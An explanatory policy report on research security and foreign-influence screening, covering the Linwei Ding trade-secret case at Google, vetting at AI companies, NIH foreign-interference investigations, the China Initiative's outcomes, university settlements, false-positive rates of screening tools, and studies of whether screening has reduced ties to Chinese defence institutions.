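In December 2023 Ding prepared an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The jury later heard about the application, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

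Google's monitoring caught Ding only near the end, when Ding uploaded more files while in China on 2 December 2023. Ding told an investigator that the files were a record of work done at Google, and signed a statement that all copies were gone. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door in the United States, at Ding's request, to make it look as if Ding were there.

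Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google's security staff received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing, The Wire China reported. They learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors there as its chief executive. They searched the older network records only after learning this, and found that Ding had uploaded more than 1,000 files in 2022 and early 2023.

Most screening methods that funders use would have missed this. A background check in 2019 could not have found ties that began in 2022. A list of risky institutions would not have helped much, because both companies were obscure start-ups. The US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding only in October 2026, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). An annual question about outside jobs would have worked only if Ding had answered it honestly. The need to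 impress investors exposed Ding, much as a scientist can reveal a hidden post by listing it on a paper.

### Theft, but not for Beijing

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out all seven espionage counts on 20 August, but he left the theft counts in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

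The US judge who acquitted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). American officials treat talent programmes as a leading warning sign, but Ding's application to one did not prove that he was stealing for the state.

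In April 2025, well before the trial, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Law360, *USA v. Ding*). On 1 September 2026 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

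### What AI companies do now

Leading AI companies have tightened their security since Ding's thefts. In 2025 OpenAI introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and increased its vetting of staff. It sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 2026. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and it separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and told the newspaper that it vets people strictly and controls what they can access. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter,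 and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

These accounts come from the companies and from unnamed people familiar with their plans. They show what the companies have set up, but not how many applicants they reject or how often those rejections are mistaken. Some of the security also appears to have come late. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports, citing five people, that employees had been raising concerns about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in 2022.

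Vetting also does little to stop outside hackers. Security assessments reportedly placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below the third level of a scale from the think tank RAND (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

In April 2026 the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine technology companies to ask how they vet staff, how many Chinese nationals they employ and how many of those have access to model weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The last question is the most useful, because a Chinese national who can copy a company's best model poses a very different risk from one who designs its website.

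### When foreign employees lost access

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a much cruder test when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, objects that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern.

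The government has a reason to care about employees' access to unreleased models. The deemed-export rules cover company staff as well as university visitors, and an employee might get a model to produce controlled information that the company never stored in a file. Just Security therefore recommends that companies log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

US law generally bars companies from refusing to hire Chinese people as a security precaution. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act generally prohibits them from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Both laws have exceptions for certain security requirements imposed by the government, but these don't cover a company's own concerns about China. People on temporary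 work visas have less protection against a preference for citizens, but a company that hired French visa holders and rejected every Chinese one would still risk a national-origin claim.

Just Security proposes matching the vetting to the job. Most employees would need only an immigration-status check and a search of restricted-party lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face checks modelled on a government security clearance. Some Chinese nationals would still need an export licence. Companies would probably have to keep them away from tests designed to draw out weapons information, because the policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse them licences.

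Most of these companies are based in California, where state law makes the deeper checks harder. An employer there that hires an outside investigator must describe the inquiry to the candidate, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

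The government could do the checking for AI companies. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 offered them help with vetting, which would let officials keep the intelligence and give the company only a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources, but candidates could no longer read the report and point out mistakes, such as the investigator confusing them with someone who has the same name.

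### Who would leave?

Broad screening would affect a large part of the field. As of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to CSET figures cited by Just Security. Just Security also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The tracker reportedly found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. That share seems high given how many work in China, so it may describe a narrower group. None of these figures measures how many researchers are Chinese citizens, and many people who studied in China have since become Americans.

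Just Security argues that treating all foreigners as suspects would push researchers towards China, which already recruits them through programmes such as Qiming. The argument is particularly strong in AI because much of what a company wants to protect is its employees' knowledge. An engineer who leaves for a laboratory in Beijing can't lawfully take the model weights, but will still know which training methods failed.

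That is a good reason to limit strict checks to a few jobs, but not to drop them. Few people need access to the weights, but any one of them could do enormous damage. Nationality would be a poor test even for those jobs. A ban on Chinese nationals would have stopped Ding, but it would not stop a spy with a convincing false American identity, and Anthropic told investors that people had applied to it under false identities.

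## How often do investigations confirm a violation?

Google's network records showed which files Linwei Ding had copied. Investigators of university researchers usually have much less evidence, such as a paper that lists a second employer missing from a grant form. The best public figures on what they find come from NIH.

*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIH received allegations about 721 scientists between 2017 and 12 June 2026. NIH contacted the scientist's institution in 273 of these cases. It has found at least one serious violation in 236 of them and no violation in 10. In the other 27, it has either found only an undisclosed affiliation or not yet reached a result.

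NIH has confirmed a serious violation in 86% of the cases it pursued, but in only 33% of all allegations. The 86% figure is high partly because NIH drops weak allegations early. Valdez (2025) told Congress in *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference* that NIH closes most of them without contacting the institution. The 33% figure may be too low, because some recent allegations may still be waiting for a decision, and NIH can close an allegation without showing that it was false.

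Neither figure shows how common violations are among scientists in general, because the 721 were not a random sample. In *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes*, Lauer (2021) wrote that violators were "a small proportion" of scientists at American institutions.

### What the 273 cases involved

The table below uses the June 2026 figures from Valdez and colleagues, with percentages worked out separately for each source of concern.

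| | NIH itself | Institution's own report | FBI | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of cases** | 135 | 85 | 53 | 273 |
| China was the country of concern | 89% | 82% | 100% | 89% |
| Scientist identified as Asian | 78% | 64% | 81% | 74% |
| Scientist identified as white | 19% | 29% | 6% | 19% |
| Undisclosed affiliation | 83% | 88% | 96% | 87% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 73% | 68% | 77% | 72% |
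| Undisclosed talent award | 37% | 48% | 92% | 51% |
| Undisclosed equity, patent or other financial interest | 16% | 27% | 19% | 20% |
| **Any serious violation** | 81% | 88% | 96% | 86% |
| Dismissal or resignation | 35% | 54% | 55% | 45% |
| Removal from NIH grants, including through job loss | 62% | 69% | 68% | 66% |

NIH's own cases came mainly from staff who noticed that grant documents and publications didn't match. This method produced the most cases but the lowest share of serious violations. Investigations nearly always confirmed the FBI's referrals, perhaps because agents named a scientist only when they already had good evidence of a talent-programme contract.

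In all, 122 scientists lost or left their jobs. Their institutions, not NIH, made the employment decisions, and the figure doesn't separate dismissals from resignations. Another 57 kept their jobs but could no longer work on NIH grants.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 657 of the allegations for signs of racial discrimination. In *Research Security* (2026), it reports that the number of investigations differed significantly by race, with Asian scientists making up the majority of cases, but that the share of cases ending in a serious violation did not differ significantly. If NIH had accused Asian scientists on weaker evidence, fewer of those accusations should have held up, so this is mildly reassuring about how NIH handles the allegations it receives. It doesn't show whether anyone searched equally hard for undisclosed ties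 to Germany or France.

### More allegations, few new cases

Three NIH reports show the recent trend, two by Valdez, Runko and colleagues (July 2025 and December 2025) and one from June 2026.

| Data up to | Scientists accused | Institution contacted | Serious violation | No violation | Review still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | 667 | 263 | 228 | 7 | 41 |
| 3 December 2025 | 691 | 271 | 237 | 8 | 33 |
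| 12 June 2026 | 721 | 273 | 236 | 10 | 26 |

Allegations rose by 54 in 15 months, but NIH contacted institutions in only ten more cases. New allegations have also been arriving faster. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Lauer and Valdez, 2024) listed 651 accused scientists in late May 2024, and their second report that year listed 657 at the end of October. The total rose by six in those five months, compared with 30 in the six months to June 2026. The pace is still far below the peak of 2018 and 2019.

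NIH has not explained why so few of the new allegations lead to a letter. The tips may be weaker, staff may not have reached them yet, or researchers may now disclose more. Institutions reported just over 10% of cases themselves in the early years but more than half in recent ones, which Valdez attributes to greater awareness of the rules.

NIH also revises its findings. Between December and June, its count of serious violations fell by one and its count of cleared scientists rose by two.

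### Omission, breach or leak?

An investigation can establish that a researcher left something off a form, that the researcher broke the terms of a grant, or that protected knowledge reached someone who had no right to it. Only the third is research theft, but people often treat all of NIH's 236 serious violations as theft.

NIH has good figures only for omissions. It found 238 undisclosed affiliations and 197 cases of undisclosed grant support, and many scientists had both.

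Breaches of grant terms are harder to count. NIH calls a violation serious if it involves undisclosed grants, talent awards, equity, patents or other financial conflicts. These omissions matter more than forgetting to list an honorary title, but the category doesn't show whether a scientist also charged two sponsors for the same work. Repayments are a rough guide to how often the government thought it had lost money. By June 2026, the government had recovered or agreed to recover about $39.6 million in 55 cases, including $17.7 million in six cases that ended through Justice Department action. But repayment doesn't prove a breach, since an institution may pay to end a dispute.

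NIH publishes no count of knowledge transfers. Lauer mentions one clear leak, by a peer reviewer who sent confidential grant applications to scientists in China, but doesn't say how many others NIH found. The three criminal convictions NIH lists were for false statements, grant fraud or tax offences, so they don't show how many leaks occurred. The true number could be well above zero, since reviewing grant paperwork is a poor way to find leaks.

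One of Lauer's disguised cases shows that some of the three findings can hold without the others. An American medical school employed a scientist year-round, while a foreign university had the same scientist on a six-month contract worth more than $500,000 a year in research funding. The scientist had a successful NIH proposal translated, submitted it to a foreign funding agency and won a second grant for the same project. When NIH asked about changes in support, the scientist said there was nothing to report. The omission and the double funding are clear, and the school refunded more than $1 million. But it is much less clear that anyone stole anything, because the ideas in the proposal were apparently the scientist's own.

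Investigators can't simply accept an innocent explanation. In another of these cases, the scientist told the medical school that a talent award was "just an honor, nothing more", but the school then found a signed contract that came with $1 million in start-up funds, a salary and a laboratory.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department prosecuted some of these cases. In November 2018 it launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and other threats linked to China. Its cases included trade-secret theft at companies, visa fraud and professors' failure to disclose Chinese posts.

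The best independent count available comes from the Los Angeles Times, cited in The China Project's *Calls to end ‘China Initiative’ intensify after Anming Hu acquittal* (2021). By September 2021, thousands of investigations had led to 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions. None of the 12 cases produced evidence of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. Outside universities, the newspaper counted 16 prosecutions for those offences and four convictions. Some trials were still to come, so these are not final conviction rates.

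Later outcomes look better for prosecutors. Bell's *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* lists 11 prominent academic cases about disclosure. Six ended in a conviction, four ended without one, and one is pending. But in one of the six, the mathematician Mingqing Xiao was convicted only of failing to report a Chinese bank account on tax returns. The jury acquitted Xiao of lying to NSF, according to Thomas (2022), *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*.

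Four well-known cases turned on rather different questions:

- **Charles Lieber**, a Harvard chemist, lied to the FBI about ties to China and did not report income from a Chinese university on tax returns. A jury convicted Lieber of both, according to Axios' *DOJ’s China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*. Prosecutors did not charge Lieber with spying.
- **Anming Hu**, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, held a post in China while working on research funded by NASA. A judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. Bell explains that Hu had filled in the disclosure form more than two years before the grant application, and that prosecutors had not proved that Hu knew it was false.
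- **Gang Chen**, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, never stood trial. A judge dismissed the case in January 2022 after prosecutors concluded that they could not sustain it, AIP reported.
- **Franklin Tao**, a chemist at the University of Kansas, hid a relationship with a Chinese university from Kansas. A jury convicted Tao on four counts in April 2022, but judges later overturned all four.

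Tao's case shows that a real omission may not be a crime. It began when a visiting scholar in an authorship dispute with Tao threatened to report Tao to the FBI as a "tech spy" unless Tao paid $300,000, according to Colorado Lawyer's *United States v. Tao* (2024). Tao faced ten charges. The trial judge threw out the jury's three fraud convictions because prosecutors had not shown a scheme to deprive the university or its funders of anything of value.

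That left one conviction for a false statement on a university form. In July 2024 an appeals court reversed it, two to one. Moritz (2024), writing for the majority in *United States v. Tao*, accepted that Tao had concealed the relationship. But a false statement is a federal crime only if it is material, meaning it could influence a government decision. The Energy Department and NSF had funded Tao's proposals before he submitted the form, and the university never asked them for more money afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-University of Kansas Professor Wins False Statement Appeal* (2024).

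The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. According to The Record's *DoJ announces new strategy for countering nation-state threats*, Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said the name had created a perception that the department unfairly targeted people of Chinese descent. Ambrose (2022) reported in *Discarding ‘China Initiative’ Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* that the department also set a higher bar for prosecuting academics.

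Republican senators objected in a letter to Olsen, pointing out that 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state (Grassley et al., 2022). That is a good reason to investigate Chinese espionage, but it does little to justify the academic cases, most of which did not allege espionage.

The low conviction rates can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, Kim's study of economic espionage cases, found differences between Asian defendants and others that may suggest prosecutors charge innocent Asian people far more often. But Kim's data could not rule out a real rise in espionage, and a defendant who escapes an espionage conviction may still be guilty. The law professor Margaret Lewis, quoted by MIT Technology Review, asked whether such figures reflected "a judicious culling of well-founded investigations"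 or "an expansive dragnet". "Dragnet" seems the better description of the academic disclosure cases, since prosecutors had to abandon several and the Los Angeles Times found no evidence of theft in any.

The initiative has not formally returned, but investigators appeared to have restarted similar inquiries by March 2025, according to Nixon Peabody's *US scientists and executives under renewed scrutiny over China ties* (2025).

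### When universities pay

The government has often found it easier to recover money from universities. Its main tool is the False Claims Act, which makes people and organisations liable if they knowingly submit false claims for federal money. They can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Because these are civil cases, the government only has to show that its account is more likely true than not, and if the university settles, the government doesn't have to prove anything.

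In July 2021 prosecutors dropped criminal charges against Qing Wang, a Cleveland Clinic researcher whom they had accused of hiding support from a Chinese university, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). But the clinic later agreed to return $3.6 million in NIH funding over the same support and pay a penalty of nearly the same amount, according to Report on Research Compliance (2024).

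Stanford paid $1.9 million to resolve allegations that 12 of its professors had not disclosed foreign support in proposals to five agencies, according to the Department of Justice's *Stanford University Agrees to Pay $1.9 Million to Resolve Allegations*. The University of Texas at San Antonio settled a case over a NASA grant whose lead researcher allegedly kept close ties with researchers in China. The case also involved papers that the university had wrongly credited to the grant, according to the Department of Justice.

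Ohio State University has settled federal allegations twice. In 2022 it paid $875,689 over one professor's foreign support, according to the Department of Justice's *Ohio State University Pays Over $875,000 to Resolve Allegations*. On 31 August 2026 it agreed to pay $2.1 million over NASA and NSF grants to the laboratory of climate researcher C.K. Shum. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* sets out the government's allegations, which Ohio State denies.

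Shum had reported posts at Chinese universities and state research organisations to Ohio State every year since at least 2014. The government says the university left these posts out of its grant applications. It also says the university learned in 2019 that Shum belonged to the Thousand Talents programme, but did not tell the agencies until 2023, after its own investigation. Higher Ed Dive reported that Ohio State dismissed Shum in January 2026. If the government's account is right, the main problem was that the university did not pass on information it already had, which a search for posts Shum had hidden from the university would have missed.

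In the agreement, the government gave up only its claims under the general law of fraud, contract and mistaken payment. It can still sue Ohio State under the False Claims Act and pursue Shum personally.

### The person who signs

Researchers now carry more of the risk. Bell explains that a 2021 law protects a university from enforcement over a researcher's omission if the university told the researcher about the duty to disclose, did not know the form was wrong, and is not controlled by the researcher. That protection would do little for a university whose own files held ten years of accurate reports. But researchers who lie to both employer and funder can bear most of the blame, because they personally certified the form.

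The certification would also make defences like Hu's and Tao's harder to use, because researchers now sign close to the time of the award and acknowledge that an omission can lead to prosecution. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the researcher knew the statement was false, and a confusing question about honorary posts would still help the defendant, so Bell goes too far in thinking that the new timing eliminates those defences.

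A funder can also punish a researcher without going to court. In August 2026, NSF's ban on the computer scientist Tao Li became public. Li had managed grants at NSF from 2015 to 2017 while taking part in two Chinese talent plans, according to NSF's inspector general. *Professor’s alleged role in China programmes leads to ban from US funding* (2026) adds that Li was involved in awarding grants to at least seven scientists who allegedly failed to disclose their own part in one of the plans. The FBI had raised its concerns with NSF in 2019, so the case took about seven years, which is a long time to leave a serious conflict of interest unresolved or to keep anyone under suspicion.

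### Why most flags can be wrong

At least one investigator had examined each of these cases. Violations are harder to detect with a tool that screens everyone, because they are rare.

In a hypothetical example, a tool screens 10,000 researchers, 1% of whom have a serious hidden tie. It flags 90% of those people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
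| Serious hidden tie | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No serious hidden tie | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | **585** | **9,415** | **10,000** |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. The tool classifies most researchers correctly, but so many of them are innocent that even a small error rate produces more wrong flags than right ones.

Making the tool more sensitive would barely help. If it caught all 100 people with hidden ties, about 17% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 90 but wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent people, nearly half of its flags would be correct. Buyers should ask how many innocent people a product flags, as well as how many hidden ties it finds.

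Human review helps a great deal, but it doesn't make the remaining flags safe to act on. Suppose an analyst clears nine in ten of the wrong flags and mistakenly clears one in ten of the right ones. That leaves about 50 innocent researchers and 81 with serious hidden ties, so more than a third of those still flagged have done nothing seriously wrong. An analyst who relies on the same information as the tool will do worse, because that information isn't enough to distinguish the two Wei Zhangs.

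The confirmation rate also depends on what the reviewer looks for. If Michael Shannon of IPTalons is right that roughly three-quarters of federally funded researchers have left something unreported, a reviewer who looks for any omission will find one for about 370 of the 495 people whom the tool wrongly flagged. Most of the flags will then seem confirmed, even though the reviewer has found mainly forgotten trips and honorary titles. A reviewer should instead test the specific suspicion that prompted the flag, for example by asking for the contract behind a suspected second job.

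A flag should therefore start an inquiry in which the researcher can see the evidence and has time to answer it before a university takes away a grant or a job. Whether this happens often depends on the employer, and people interviewed by GAO said universities may put their relationship with the funder ahead of defending a researcher. One interviewee said that university appeals often give researchers too little information to dispute the accusation. NIH officials told GAO that researchers could appeal directly to the agency, but that nobody had ever done so.

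## Does screening reduce risky ties?

Confirmed cases show that investigators can find risky ties, but not whether screening reduces them. Success could mean fewer ties to institutions that work for a foreign military, fewer hidden ties, or less transfer of useful knowledge to that military.

The published studies mostly count joint papers and printed affiliations. They can't count hidden ties, and NIH's totals of undisclosed posts depend partly on how hard NIH looks for them. To measure what a foreign army learned from these ties, a government would need intelligence about that army's weapons programmes, which it would be unlikely to publish.

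Fewer joint papers do not necessarily mean that researchers are sharing less knowledge. Suppose a professor in Texas stops writing papers with a colleague at Beihang University but still talks to the colleague every week. A study of publications would count this as a success, although the colleague may be learning just as much and the tie is now harder to see.

### A 30% fall in visible ties

The broadest evidence comes from an October 2026 study by Xueying Han of Digital Science. Han examined more than 3 million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal support, covering about 1.9 million researchers with American affiliations, and matched affiliations to the restricted-entity lists of the United States and its allies.

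The share of papers with a listed affiliation fell by 30% between 2018 and 2025, presumably in relative terms (from 10% to 7%, for example). Only 2% of the researchers had both an American and a listed affiliation in the same year. Among people with both kinds, 48.2% held the American one for 24 months or less. They apparently numbered 14,549, which would put the whole group at about 30,000.

The importance of the fall depends on how Han handled changes to the lists, which the company's announcement does not explain. If Han applied the latest lists to every year, ties to a fixed group of institutions fell by 30%. If Han used each year's lists, the fall is more impressive, because governments kept adding institutions, which should have pushed the share up. The 24-month figure also calls for caution, because a scientist who spent four years in Ohio but published from there for only two could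 look like a short-term visitor in publication data.

Screening is only one possible cause of the fall. *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)* (2022) describes a sharp drop in China's international collaboration in 2021, especially with the United States. During the pandemic, American visas for Chinese students had fallen to about a tenth of their earlier level. Many of the screening rules also came late. The Pentagon's 2023 decision matrix, for example, cannot have had much effect on papers published in 2024 from work done two years earlier.

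Growth in China's total output can also lower the share of its papers with foreign co-authors. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that this share fell from about 23% in 2018 to about 18% in 2025. But total output more than doubled, so the number of such papers rose from roughly 140,000 to 230,000. Han's 30% is also a fall in a share, so it does not by itself show how far the number of papers fell.

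Digital Science sells a screening product, Dimensions Research Security, that draws on the database Han used. The finding that exposure is modest and declining is somewhat more credible because it does little to help sales. The finding about short stays is more convenient for the company, because it supports Han's advice that institutions should screen all researchers consistently.

### The House committee's 1,400 papers

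The House China committee reached a much gloomier conclusion in its September 2025 report, *Fox in the Henhouse*. Its investigators found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved a Chinese institution. More than 700 of them involved what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), rounds this up to about 800.

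The committee defines that base broadly, to include army institutes, weapons manufacturers and every university that SASTIND, the defence-industry agency, helps to supervise. A paper co-written with a mathematician at Shanghai Jiao Tong University therefore counts the same as one co-written with a missile engineer.

The Associated Press' *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* puts the grants that funded the 1,400 papers at more than $2.5 billion. The joint work probably cost much less, because that figure is the full value of the grants, which may also have paid for dozens of other papers.

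These findings do not contradict Han's, since the share of papers with listed partners could fall by 30% and still leave hundreds of such papers. The committee's investigators also used Digital Science's database, so the two sets of findings are not independent. The committee's count covers a single two-year period and can't show whether ties were becoming more or less common. The committee acknowledges in a footnote that the Pentagon had awarded many of the grants before that period began.

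The Chinese embassy called the report "groundless". Carnegie Science, a Washington research institute whose geophysicist appears in the report, replied that the work was unclassified and publicly available, and that the NSF, not the Pentagon, had paid for it.

University representatives found more specific mistakes, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). The committee had used AI tools for part of its work. It named a laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, although the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. It also treated a paper on single-electron transistors as Pentagon-funded, although the paper only referred to work the US military had funded. Committee officials declined to comment.

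Two mistakes don't discredit a count of 1,400, but the transistor paper appears to be one of the report's case studies, which investigators presumably checked more carefully than the rest.

The committee also obtained rare evidence about knowledge reaching the military, in a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to the document, a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". The claim deserves to be taken seriously, though Chinese officials may have exaggerated what the partnership achieved. It concerns one long collaboration and does not show whether screening has made such cases rarer.

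### Forty-five defence laboratories

Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, used a much narrower definition, counting only work with laboratories that China itself designates as defence laboratories. Between January 2019 and July 2025, American researchers wrote nearly 1,800 articles with people at 45 of these laboratories. Three laboratories that specialise in materials for military aerospace accounted for about a third of the articles.

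Only 313 of the articles acknowledged US federal funding. NSF provided nearly 72% of that money, which suggests that the risk does not lie mainly in Pentagon grants.

This is better evidence of risk than the committee's 700 papers, because a Chinese defence laboratory exists to serve the armed forces. Stoff and colleagues conclude that such collaborations "continue unabated". Their total can't show whether the collaborations have slowed, because it would be the same whether most of the articles appeared in 2019 or in 2025. They support the SAFE Research Act, Moolenaar's bill to restrict such collaborations, and two of them contributed data and software to the House committee's report.

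### Before and after listing

A more direct test is to follow an institution's collaborations before and after the US government adds it to the Entity List. Lu and Xiao (2025) tried this in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, using more than 360,000 papers from the Seven Sons of National Defence. These universities' joint work with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then declined. All seven were on the list by the end of 2020.

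Over the same period, the seven universities' work with other Chinese institutions and with third countries kept growing. The pandemic is therefore a poor explanation on its own, since it should have disrupted work with France as well as with the United States.

The Entity List is harder to credit, because the decline began before the Commerce Department had listed all seven universities. Beihang had been on the list since 2001, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, so its American collaborations apparently grew for more than a decade despite the listing. That makes sense, since the list controls exports rather than joint research. Listing may have reduced collaboration only once universities, funders and visa officers began to treat it as a warning.

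Lu and Xiao accept that they have not estimated a causal effect. To do so, they would need to compare the seven universities that the government listed with similar Chinese universities that it did not. If American ties with both groups fell equally, the cause would probably be something that affected all of China.

Wagner compared fields instead of institutions. If screening were discouraging the riskiest work, China's foreign collaborations should have shrunk most in fields close to military uses. The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, physics, engineering and similar fields, but by 8 to 24 points in others, such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. Wagner concludes that the policies made every collaboration harder, and that scientists gave up the ones they valued least.

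That is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of American screening. It includes China's partners in every country, and the fields are so broad that "engineering" covers both bridges and missiles. Wagner acknowledges that the data can't show whether any policy caused the changes. The changes are still a good reason not to assume that fewer ties means less danger, because a country could lose its joint papers on nursing and keep those on radar.

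### Ties that move or disappear from view

Lu and Xiao's results suggest that some work moved elsewhere. A materials scientist in Harbin who loses an American partner may find a French one with the same skills. An American funder would record one fewer risky tie, although the Chinese laboratory may have lost very little.

Americans could also replace a listed Chinese partner with an unlisted one. Neither Wagner nor Lu and Xiao tracked these replacements, which matter a great deal for judging the lists. The lists would succeed if a civilian university replaced a missile laboratory, but not if the replacement were an unlisted institute doing the same military work.

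*Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)* reports a fall in the number of authors who listed addresses in both countries, and treats it as direct evidence of political tension. Many of these authors may have given up a second post, but some may have kept it and stopped listing the address. The Pentagon's matrix now gives Americans a reason to leave it out.

Authors could also omit their funding acknowledgements. Han's study covers papers that acknowledge federal support, so if Americans stopped acknowledging it on papers with listed partners, the measured share would fall even if the work stayed the same. Omitting the acknowledgement is risky because funders require it, and none of these studies shows how often it happens.

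Stoff and colleagues found that most of the defence laboratories in their data leave the word "defence" out of their official English names, and this omission also hides some ties. The laboratories may have chosen those names long before Western screening began, so the omission is not evidence that they were responding to it.

Wagner also compared the vocabulary in samples of computer science papers from 2014–2017 and 2019–2023. "Jamming" became about half as common in papers with a Chinese address, while its use rose almost fivefold worldwide. Use of "malware" fell by 83% in papers with a Chinese address and by 11% worldwide. Wagner reads this as a sign that authors were describing their work in safer terms.

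The evidence is mixed. The word "drone" became about seven times as common in the Chinese papers, and a group trying to hide military uses would surely have avoided that word too. The samples are small and include Chinese papers with no foreign authors, so the changes may just reflect what Chinese computer scientists were working on.

### What the agencies know about their own results

Funders should be able to provide better evidence, because they see the proposals they refuse. The Pentagon's 2023 policy requires its components to report twice a year how many reviews they carried out and how many proposals they rejected, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2024). The Pentagon does not appear to publish the totals.

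One Pentagon agency, DARPA, which funds ambitious long-term research, presented some figures to universities in August 2024 (Watkins, 2024, *DARPA Fundamental Research Risk-Based Security Reviews Policy and Process*). The figures cover applicants whom DARPA already wanted to fund.

| Result | October 2022 to December 2023 | From January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation needed | 331 | 219 |
| Mitigation suggested | 26 | 1 |
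| Mitigation recommended | 7 | 2 |
| Mitigation required | 6 | 1 |
| Prohibited | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **370** | **223** |

The share with any kind of mitigation fell from about 11% to 2%. DARPA replaced its screening policy in December 2023, exactly when the first period ended and the second began, so the fall may reflect only a more lenient policy and not researchers cutting their risky ties. Watkins also doesn't specify whether the figures count people or proposals.

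DARPA refused nobody in either period. In one of Watkins's examples, a researcher had several current posts and grants from bodies connected to the Chinese government. DARPA wanted to keep the researcher, so the university agreed to send it an updated list of collaborations every three months and to approve any new foreign ones. The success of such conditions depends on somebody checking them. The House committee reported in 2025 that the Pentagon did not monitor grants after awarding them, even when it had required mitigation. The Pentagon has since announced annual spot checks.

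The Pentagon's inspector general found similar weaknesses in May 2025. According to C4ISRNET, the Pentagon had two people overseeing more than 27,000 academic research awards. About 80% of the Air Force transactions that inspectors sampled lacked documents that could reveal a problematic relationship. The Air Force and DARPA admitted they had not done the required annual checks for banned talent programmes. Without such documents and checks, an agency can't know whether hidden ties are becoming rarer.

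NSF intended its quantum pilot to collect data and assess "key metrics", according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore. But NSF officials told GAO that they were handling mitigation case by case and did not yet know enough to write down risk levels or standard responses. GAO replied that even a temporary written process would improve the information the pilot produced. Reviewers can't easily learn which mitigation measures work if they handle similar cases differently.

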